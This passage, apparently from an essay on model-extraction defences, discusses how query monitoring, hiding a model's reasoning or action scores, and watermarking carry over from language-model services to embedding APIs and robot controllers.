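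Monitoring is harder to carry over from language models to embedding services and robots. Anthropic and OpenAI can look for suspicious patterns because every query passes through their servers. An embedding service also sees every query, but its honest customers routinely encode millions of documents, so high volume alone is weak evidence of extraction. If a robot's controller runs inside the machine, the model's owner may see no queries, and so might be unable to tell a buyer who is recording the robot's movements to copy the controller from one who is only using it. Owners who keep the controller on their own servers can monitor and limit queries, but the robot then depends on a fast and reliable connection, which is a serious drawback for a machine that needs a new command many times a second.

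Language-model providers can also withhold the model's reasoning, which helps a copier a lot and which customers can do without for many purposes. An encoder returns a single vector, with nothing comparable to remove, and most controllers go straight from the observation to the command. A controller's action scores are the nearest equivalent, but the Atari results of Rusu and colleagues suggest that hiding them often gives only modest protection.

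Watermarks may suit policies better than embeddings. When a robot arm can go around a cup on either side, the owner can choose the side by a secret rule without changing the result for the customer. Language models have similar freedom in their choice of words. Embeddings have less, because customers compare vectors with one another and any change in a vector's position can alter a search. But the watermarks in the text benchmark often failed to transfer to the surrogate, and a copied policy would have to learn the watermark from far fewer recordings than the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's report.
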